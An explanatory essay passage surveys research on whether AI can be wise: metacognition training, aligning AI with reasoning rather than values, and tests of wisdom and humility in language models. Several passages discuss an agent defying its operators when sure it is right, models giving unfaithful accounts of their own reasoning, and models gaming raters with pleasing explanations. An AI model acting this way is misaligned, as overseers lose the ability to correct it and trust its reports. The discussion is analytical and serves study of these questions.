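Johnson and colleagues suggest two changes to training. Developers could first train a model to select the right strategy, such as when to be intellectually humble, and then train it to carry the strategy out. Alternatively, they could require both a strategy and an answer, and reward only the correct combination. Suppose a patient has unfamiliar symptoms and the right response is to request the missing history. Ordinary training would reward any request for it. The second method would withhold the reward if the model's strategy was to request more information in every case.

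This assumes that the strategy a model names is the one it used, which the tests in the next section call into question. It also requires a standard for judging which strategy is right. Johnson and colleagues propose judging by either what a wise human would do or how acceptable the model's explanations are. The second standard could bring back the original problem, because a model could learn to give explanations that please the judge.

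Training may not be enough in any case. Johnson and colleagues suspect that human metacognition is mainly a product of evolution, while people learn most object-level strategies from experience. No amount of exposure to language will teach a squirrel to talk, and perhaps current models likewise lack the right architecture. Among the remedies they list are:

- Checkpoints that pause a model when its uncertainty is too high. Entropy is one measure of this uncertainty. A model that gives two diagnoses a probability of 50 percent each has an entropy of 1 bit, while one that splits them 95 to 5 has about 0.29 bits. A limit of 0.5 bits would stop the first model but not the second, even if the second were confidently wrong.
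- Reliability scores for sources, which fall when a source leads to errors. In a simple Bayesian version, a source that has been right 8 times out of 10 scores (8 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 0.75. One more error lowers the score to 9/13, or about 0.69.
- Debates between separately trained systems, which would cross-examine an answer before anyone relied on it.

Johnson and colleagues doubt the present architecture mainly because a language model produces one token, a word or part of a word, at a time, and adds it to the text from which it predicts the next. They concede that this allows some planning, such as preparing a rhyme in a poem, but they describe models as lacking explicit planning and think this may explain the models' trouble with metacognition. This argument has quickly become weaker, because by late 2026 agents built on language models often complete software tasks that would take a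 skilled person a day or more. These agents can write out a plan, test the result and revise the plan when something fails. The plan becomes part of the text that the model reads, so predicting one token at a time does not rule out explicit planning.

The agents' success does not show that they have perspectival metacognition, though. Software failures usually produce clear signs, such as error messages. The siblings' quarrel has no such signs, so an agent that debugs well might still handle it badly.

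### Good reasoning instead of the right values

AI alignment means ensuring that AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Johnson and colleagues ask which people's goals those should be. Some users want a model only to give accurate information, while others also want it to avoid reinforcing harmful stereotypes. Philosophers disagree about whether to maximize average or total well-being, and about how much the rest of nature matters. Values also change over time. A machine aligned with the prevailing values of 1750 would have accepted slavery, and some of today's values may also be wrong.

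They therefore propose aligning AI with good reasoning strategies rather than with the "right" values. One such strategy is a bias toward inaction, in which an AI refrains from an action if it risks harm according to any one of several conflicting norms. Metacognition would help the AI learn what those norms are and avoid overconfidence about them. They also want AI to work within institutions such as governments and markets, which already help people with different interests live together.

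An obvious objection is that nobody can balance interests without first deciding whose interests count. An AI advising the siblings would have to decide whether the parish has a say and whether their dead mother still does. The church service looks better if the parish counts, but the lake may be better if it doesn't. The bias toward inaction also involves a value judgment, because it treats harm from acting as worse than harm from waiting. If every plan offends someone and the AI recommends none, the siblings will have no answer for the undertaker on Friday.

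Wisdom researchers have not solved this problem for people either. In the symposium by Sternberg and colleagues, Ferrari says the question of how far moral consideration should extend remains unresolved.

Johnson and colleagues do not answer the objection directly, but one can draw a reply from their text. They want people and AI to keep adjusting their judgments about particular cases and their general principles until the two agree, a state that the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. Nobody would need to decide permanently whose interests count. This is an advantage over fixing values in advance, because people could correct their mistakes. But someone would still have to decide who takes part, so the proposal reduces the need for value judgments but does not remove it.

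Johnson and colleagues have made their claim more cautious. In the abstract of their first preprint, from November 2024, they offered wise AI as an alternative to aligning AI with specific human values. In 2026 they recommended wise social interaction "in addition to or perhaps instead of alignment". Recommending it in addition to alignment is easier to defend than recommending it as a replacement.

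### Does wise reasoning make people cooperate?

A machine could reason well and still use its reasoning for bad ends. Johnson and colleagues hope that wise AI would tend to favour the common good, because wise people do. As evidence they cite *Wise Deliberation Sustains Cooperation* (Grossmann, Brienza and Bobocel, 2017), which reports three online experiments with a public goods game.

In the first, each player received 40 cents and could put any part of it into a pool shared by four people. The experimenters doubled the pool and divided it equally. If everyone gave everything, each player would end up with 80 cents. But if one player gave nothing while the other three gave everything, that player would end up with a dollar and the others with only 60 cents. Each cent a player gave returned half a cent to that player, so selfish players would do best by giving nothing.

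The 634 participants also described a recent conflict with a friend and rated how wisely they had reasoned about it. For the decision about giving, some had to answer within 10 seconds, others had to wait at least 10 seconds, and the rest had no time instructions. Among people with low wisdom scores, being told to deliberate reduced giving, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Among those with high scores, giving rose slightly, but this could easily have been chance. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant.

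In the second experiment, some participants thought about their decision in the first person and others in the third person. In the third experiment, the survey page had a logo that read either "here and now" or "bird's-eye view". People who took longer to decide gave less if they had the first-person instructions or the "here and now" logo, but not if they had the third-person instructions or the "bird's-eye view" logo. Telling people to wait had no significant direct effect on giving in the third experiment. The main pattern is based on how long people actually took, and slow deciders may differ from fast ones in other ways.

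The results support a weaker conclusion than the one Johnson and colleagues draw. Wise reasoning seems to keep people from talking themselves out of cooperating. It did not make them more generous from the start, since wise reasoners who decided spontaneously gave no more than anyone else. The effects were small to moderate, and the participants played a single round with anonymous strangers.

Applying this to machines raises a further difficulty. Participants who took the observer's view wrote more about morality and their ties to others, and people who wrote about these things gave more. Stepping back may have reminded them of ideals they already held. A machine without such ideals might use the extra time to find a better way of exploiting the other players. A language model might have learned cooperative ideals from human writing or later training, but then its cooperation would come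 from those ideals and not from metacognition alone.

### What the other definitions would add

The Berlin paradigm is the easiest for a machine to satisfy, because raters could apply its five criteria to a model's text without asking whether the model cares about anyone or has experienced grief. Ardelt's objection to the paradigm would apply even more strongly to a model. If reading about grief gives a person only theoretical knowledge of it, a model that has learned about grief entirely from text has only theoretical knowledge too.

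Sternberg's balance theory adds values and a purpose. A machine would have to use its abilities for a common good, and it is debatable whether a goal that developers have trained into it counts as its own value. His original version also relies on tacit knowledge, much of which people can't put into words. A model trained on text might miss some of it, though novels and letters often show what their writers could not have stated as a rule. The theory also requires a wise person to balance their own interests against those of others. If a machine has no interests, it has none of its own to weigh, but its maker's interests may take their place. An assistant that steered grieving families toward its maker's funeral business would fail Sternberg's test, just as the aunt does when she favours one niece.

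Glück and Weststrate's elephant model requires concern for others and emotion regulation, and it also covers understanding and calming other people's emotions. Lacking feelings would seem to help a machine in one way, because anger could not keep it from using what it knows. But Glück points out in the symposium that people can be too detached as well as too upset. A politician with no personal relationship to a group of constituents, for example, may overlook how strongly they feel. An AI that never gets angry might likewise overlook how much the eldest daughter's two years of nursing matter to her. Jeste and colleagues avoided part of this problem by giving the machine the task of helping users regulate their emotions instead of regulating its own.

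Sternberg's tree theory is the most demanding definition, because it requires doing the right thing despite opposition. His examples of wise people include Socrates, Nelson Mandela and Malala Yousafzai, who suffered for what they did. AI agents can act, but it is unclear what one would sacrifice if it refused an order and its developers shut it down or retrained it. This kind of courage could also be dangerous in a machine. If an agent defied its operators because it was sure it was right, outside observers couldn't tell whether its judgment was excellent or terrible. The bias toward inaction that Johnson and colleagues recommend would make such defiance less likely, but it would also make the agent less wise by Sternberg's standard.

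### What Sternberg and Glück say about AI

These requirements follow from the theories. In their own remarks on AI, Sternberg and Glück mostly discuss what it does to or for people, and neither says in the symposium whether a machine could be wise.

Sternberg calls himself "deeply skeptical of AI", mainly because he thinks people who hand their thinking over to it become less intelligent, creative and wise. He comes closest to discussing wisdom in machines in an article with the psychologist David Preiss. In *Human Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom*, Preiss and Sternberg (2025) describe analytical, creative and ethical reasoning as skills that "remain uniquely human". They also write that expertise comes from genuine experience and reflection on it, not merely from acquiring knowledge or copying other people's material. This suggests they would not call today's language models wise, but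 their article is about education and they do not develop the point.

Preiss and Sternberg cite a field study of about 1,000 high school students, who practised mathematics with one of two AI tutors, as evidence that AI weakens human abilities. Compared with students without AI, those with a tutor resembling ChatGPT did 48 percent better while they had it but 17 percent worse once they lost access. The second tutor, designed to support learning, raised performance by 127 percent and largely prevented the later decline. The study did not measure wisdom, but it supports the worry about relying on AI and suggests that the effect depends heavily on how the tutor is designed.

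Glück is more hopeful. She thinks AI may help researchers understand how people reach wise solutions to complex problems, and how to design and adapt such solutions. She adds that people can use AI "for deeply unwise purposes".

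## Tests of wisdom in language models

In 2024 the BBC published a small test of wisdom in chatbots. In *Dear AI*, the science writer David Robson describes asking Igor Grossmann whether one could measure an AI's wise reasoning. Grossmann wrote prompts based on the advice-column letters from his research and gave them to two leading models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus. Three research assistants scored the replies.

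One letter came from a newly married woman whose husband wants them to go to bed at the same time, even when she doesn't feel like it. GPT-4 replied that the outcome depended on how well the couple could communicate and respect each other's needs. It called the husband's behaviour controlling and unhealthy, and recommended an honest talk, a compromise and, if that failed, counselling. Robson gives the scores but not the scorers' reasons, so the last column is a guess at them:

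| Aspect of wise reasoning | Score (out of 3) | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility of change | 2 | The couple could live happily together if they came to respect each other's preferences |
| Search for compromise | 2 | They could agree on one bedtime or accept two |
| Resolution of the conflict | 2 | Talking may settle it, and counselling is there if it doesn't |
| Intellectual humility | 0 | GPT-4 judged the marriage from one letter by one spouse |
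| Different perspectives | 0 | It never asked why the bedtime matters to the husband |

A wise adviser would at least consider that the husband might sleep badly alone, or that bedtime might be the only hour the couple has together. Still, the score of zero for perspectives seems harsh, since the reply mentions both partners' needs.

Grossmann concluded that the models could be seen as "doing better than humans on a range of dimensions, except for intellectual humility". That is generous, because the bedtime scores, which Robson calls fairly typical of both models, also include a zero for perspectives. Grossmann warned that the analysis was "quick and dirty". Nobody gave the same prompts to people, so the comparison with humans is rough, and both models are now long out of date. The pilot is most useful for suggesting the hypothesis that models find compromises easily but are poor at noticing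 what they don't know.

### Admitting ignorance

The easiest part of intellectual humility to measure is whether a model admits that it doesn't know a fact. Testers can ask it factual questions, take those it fails to answer correctly, and count how often it guessed instead of declining. A low rate isn't enough to make a model good, though, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

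Such a test also covers only a small part of what Grossmann means by humility. Each question asks for a fact, so the model only has to assess whether it can answer correctly. In the bedtime letter, nobody asks about the husband's motives, so the model has to detect unprompted that they are missing. Admitting ignorance isn't always enough either. In the funeral quarrel, the aunt has to give advice by Friday even though nobody knows what the mother wanted.

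*Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) examines what AI agents do when they have reason to doubt something. Suppose an agent believes that a figure is 78.4 percent, then finds a source that gives 71.2 percent. A humble agent would notice the conflict, look for more evidence and, if it still couldn't resolve the conflict, tell the user. Sun and colleagues measured these three steps separately. For the third, they counted how often an agent's final answer admitted any uncertainty when the task contained conflicting information and the agent got it wrong.

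In one part of the study, the agents' accuracy fell sharply when they received factual questions with two passages that contradicted each other. An agent built on GPT-5 answered 3.2 percent of these questions correctly, compared with 58.4 percent when the passages agreed. Across the whole study, some of the more accurate agents noticed conflicts while they worked but gave wrong answers without mentioning any doubt. The agents mentioned the conflicting answers most often in the first tenth of their work. These agents seem to have monitored their thinking to some extent but not controlled it enough.

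Changing the agents' instructions often made them admit uncertainty more, but also made them less accurate. So humility may reduce accuracy, at least when it comes from a prompt. However, the measure of whether an agent noticed a problem is rough. GPT-5 did the scoring, and three people who labelled a sample by hand agreed with each other on this only 76 percent of the time.

### Emotions and everyday dilemmas

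Glück and Weststrate's elephant model also requires people to understand and regulate emotions. Language models do well on tests of understanding. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports that six models averaged 81 percent on five standard tests, compared with a human average of 56 percent in the studies that originally validated them. These tests measure knowledge about emotions, not the ability to regulate one's own, so a bereavement counsellor who shouts at her brother would probably do well on them too.

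Models seem weaker at turning good principles into practical advice. *D2VBench* (2026) presents everyday dilemmas in which values conflict and lists possible courses of action for each. Some of the models' answers matched none of the options, and the researchers examined 100 of these by hand. In 62, the model suggested turning to an institution, for example by calling the police or filing a lawsuit. The other 38 offered respectable moral statements but little guidance on what to do.

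Johnson and colleagues count deferring to other people's expertise as a wise strategy, and GPT-4's suggestion of counselling for the married couple was reasonable. But deference is wise only if the expert is better placed to help. Telling the three siblings to see a lawyer would protect the adviser from blame and probably make the quarrel worse. The 100 answers were sampled from those that didn't fit, so they don't show how often models avoid a decision in general.

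### Recognizing wisdom in other people's words

Language models are fairly good at finding signs of wise reasoning in what people write. In *Shadows of wisdom*, Stavropoulos, Crone and Grossmann (2024) had models look for intellectual humility, perspective-taking, open-mindedness and the search for a compromise in accounts of a workplace conflict written by 347 Canadian and American adults. They then compared the results with the judgments of expert human coders.

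The models agreed with the experts more than 80 percent of the time. That alone could mean little. If only one account in ten shows humility, two coders who each pick a tenth of the accounts at random will agree on 82 percent of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The best models had a median kappa of 0.80, which is high on a scale where random coding would score 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. They did somewhat worse on intellectual humility than on the other qualities.

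The two best systems were GPT-4, after it had seen a few examples, and RoB-ELoC, which combined a much smaller language model with a statistical classifier. RoB-ELoC can sort texts into categories but cannot give advice, so a system can recognize wise reasoning without being able to produce it or use it to make decisions. GPT-4 could identify perspective-taking in strangers' accounts of their conflicts, but its own advice on the bedtime quarrel scored zero for perspective-taking.

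This ability could make wisdom research much cheaper, since trained raters are its main expense. But a model that works well on one kind of text may not work on another. *Chrysalis* (2025), a study of learning with AI, used GPT-4o to look for intellectual humility in people's messages. GPT-4o found more when the AI tutored people (an average of 0.242 on a scale from 0 to 1) than when they taught the AI (0.101). The researchers justified the method by citing the 80 percent agreement that Stavropoulos and colleagues had found. But that figure comes from accounts of workplace conflicts, and humility was the quality the best models coded least well.

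### A proposed benchmark

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems. Johnson and colleagues point out that benchmarks for metacognition have mostly measured calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When a calibrated model is 80 percent confident, it is right about 80 percent of the time. Psychologists know how to measure calibration well, even in animals, but measuring it requires questions with definite answers.

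To test models for wisdom, Johnson and colleagues would start from the tasks that Grossmann and others use with people. Testers would write new dilemmas, ask a model to reflect on what should happen next, and have raters score its reasoning as well as its answer. Other models could do the rating if their scores converged. The dilemmas would need to be detailed, because a model can't adapt its advice to circumstances they leave out.

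Some dilemmas would concern the AI's own actions, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request. For example, the eldest daughter might ask an AI agent to book the church in the name of all three siblings without telling the other two. A model might give excellent advice about the quarrel and still make the booking. Johnson and colleagues consider the benchmark only a first step because nothing can replace real-world experience. They want developers to introduce such systems slowly.

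A more detailed proposal, by Piran (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)*, tests whether a model changes its advice for the right reasons. The model advises on a problem that develops in stages. Some developments are good reasons to reconsider, while others are only pressure. In Piran's example, an organization wants to publish research data:

| Stage | What happens | Good advice |
|---|---|---|
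| 0 | The file contains records of individual participants | Withhold it and propose publishing checked totals |
| 1 | The totals pass the checks | Publish the totals only |
| 2 | The sponsor demands the original file | Still publish the totals only |
| 3 | An audit finds that someone could reconstruct individual records | Pause and investigate |
| 4 | Someone repeats the request more confidently | Keep the pause |
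| 5 | A review approves corrected totals | Publish them |

The facts change at stages 1, 3 and 5. A model that always refuses to publish gives good advice after only the stage 3 change, because the new facts happen to support its position. It gets credit for resisting pressure at stage 4 but not at stage 2, when its position is already wrong. Using several stages lets the test distinguish steadiness from stubbornness, which a single question cannot do.

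Piran's overall score is a model's lowest rate on nine components, multiplied by 100. In one invented example, the rates range from 0.75 to 0.90, so the score is 75, although the average would be 84. The score uses the lowest rate so that being very good at handling evidence can't make up for ignoring the people affected.

Nobody has yet validated the method. Piran reports ratings from an earlier set of criteria, which seven physicians and two AI researchers used to judge six chatbot set-ups on five medical cases. The lowest average, 2.70 out of 4, was for considering long-term consequences. Piran presents these ratings to illustrate how scoring rules affect results, not to rank the chatbots.

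The method also requires a panel to decide in advance which advice is acceptable, which is manageable for a data release but much harder for a funeral. Piran addresses this by scoring a model separately under each reasonable set of assumptions, so the siblings' adviser could get different scores depending on whether the parish's wishes count. This makes the value judgments visible, but people still have to make them.

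### Leaked tests and flattering self-ratings

Published tests can end up in a model's training data, and advice-column letters have appeared in both newspapers and research papers. Johnson and colleagues therefore want new problems that have the same structure as the old ones but look different, so that a model can't reuse an answer to a familiar letter. The scoring criteria have also been published, however, and new problems wouldn't hide them. Participants in the Berlin studies didn't know what the raters were looking for, but a model may have learned from dozens of papers that raters reward considering other viewpoints and admitting uncertainty.

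Questionnaires are even less suitable for models than for people. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) compared models with human experts in assessing neurodevelopmental disorders. On a self-report scale of intellectual humility, the models averaged 41.43 and the experts 29.03, a gap of about 1.5 standard deviations of the experts' scores. Yet the models' decisions about disability benefits were no more consistent with their own assessments of how well people functioned than the experts' decisions were. Grossmann's pilot tested different models and found that humility was what they lacked most. The high self-ratings therefore seem more likely to overstate models' humility than to measure it accurately.

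Many models also fail to give valid answers to such questionnaires. In *AIPsychoBench* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025), six models gave valid answers to human scales only 70 percent of the time on average. Often a model replied that, as an AI, it had no preference. Scores shifted by 5 to 20 percent on 43 of 112 subscales when the questions were in a different language.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *AI Psychometrics*. They gave four older models a survey about online shopping and found that the answers generally met the usual criteria of validity. For example, answers to questions about the same attitude tended to correlate, as people's do. But the survey included statements such as "I will definitely purchase products again from Amazon," and language models do not shop. So passing these checks shows that a model has learned how people's answers relate to each other,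 not that it has the attitude itself, and the same would be true of a wisdom scale.

### Text that sounds wise

Open-ended answers avoid these problems, but they have to be scored by raters, who may reward good writing rather than wisdom. In 2023, The Conversation's *Move over agony aunt* reported a study that used 50 questions from ten advice columns. People judged ChatGPT's advice to be better than the columnists'. Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* objects to drawing conclusions from such ratings, because people don't always recognize good advice.

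For *The Wisdom Turing Test* (2025), an episode of Grossmann's podcast On Wisdom, listeners answered questions about how to live wisely, and the hosts mixed in one set of answers from an AI. The audience voted on who was wisest and guessed which answers came from the AI. When the hosts revealed the results in a second episode, one of them concluded that telling human from machine insight was harder than he had hoped. However, the vote measured only how wise the answers sounded to listeners. The questions were also general, so they did not test whether an AI would misjudge a particular quarrel.

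Trained raters with fixed criteria should be harder to impress, but they can still mistake signs of wisdom, such as expressions of uncertainty, for wisdom itself. *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (2026) found frequent expressions of uncertainty in over half of the responses from each of four models that judged everyday moral situations. None of the models declined to judge. A rater who counted words like "perhaps" would call these models humble, even if those words had no effect on the advice. Length may also mislead raters, since people who speak longer score higher on wise reasoning, and models can write long answers on request.

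Piran deals with this by giving no credit for length, cautious wording or lists of the people affected unless they influence the decision. Under that rule, GPT-4 would gain nothing by adding that the husband may have his reasons. It would have to use that possibility, for example by suggesting that the wife ask him before she calls him controlling.

### Reasoning that may not be the real reasoning

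Scoring a model's written reasoning makes sense only if that reasoning produced the answer, and often it didn't. Johnson and colleagues conclude, partly from Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, that models make up explanations instead of observing their own thinking.

*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* cites an example from earlier research, in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to add 36 and 59. The model answered correctly, using many mechanisms in parallel, including one that responds to sums near 92. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described intermediate steps that did not match this process. On another calculation, its description was accurate. A model's account of how it reached an answer may therefore be true or false, and the account alone is not enough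 to tell which.

Johnson and colleagues propose rewarding a model only when its stated strategy and its answer are both right. A serious difficulty is that the model might learn to write "I should consider the husband's view" while reaching its answer in some other way. Using the same criteria only for testing is safer, as long as developers don't then train their models to do well on the test.

Testers can also check a model's stated reason by changing the facts of the case, and Piran plans to include such checks. Suppose a model recommends a church funeral and explains that the mother once asked for one. The testers could remove her request and run the case again. If the model still recommends the church just as firmly, the request probably had little to do with its advice. The testers could also keep the facts the same but have the son repeat his demand more angrily. His anger might change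 the advice about how to talk to him, but it shouldn't change the advice about what to do with the ashes.
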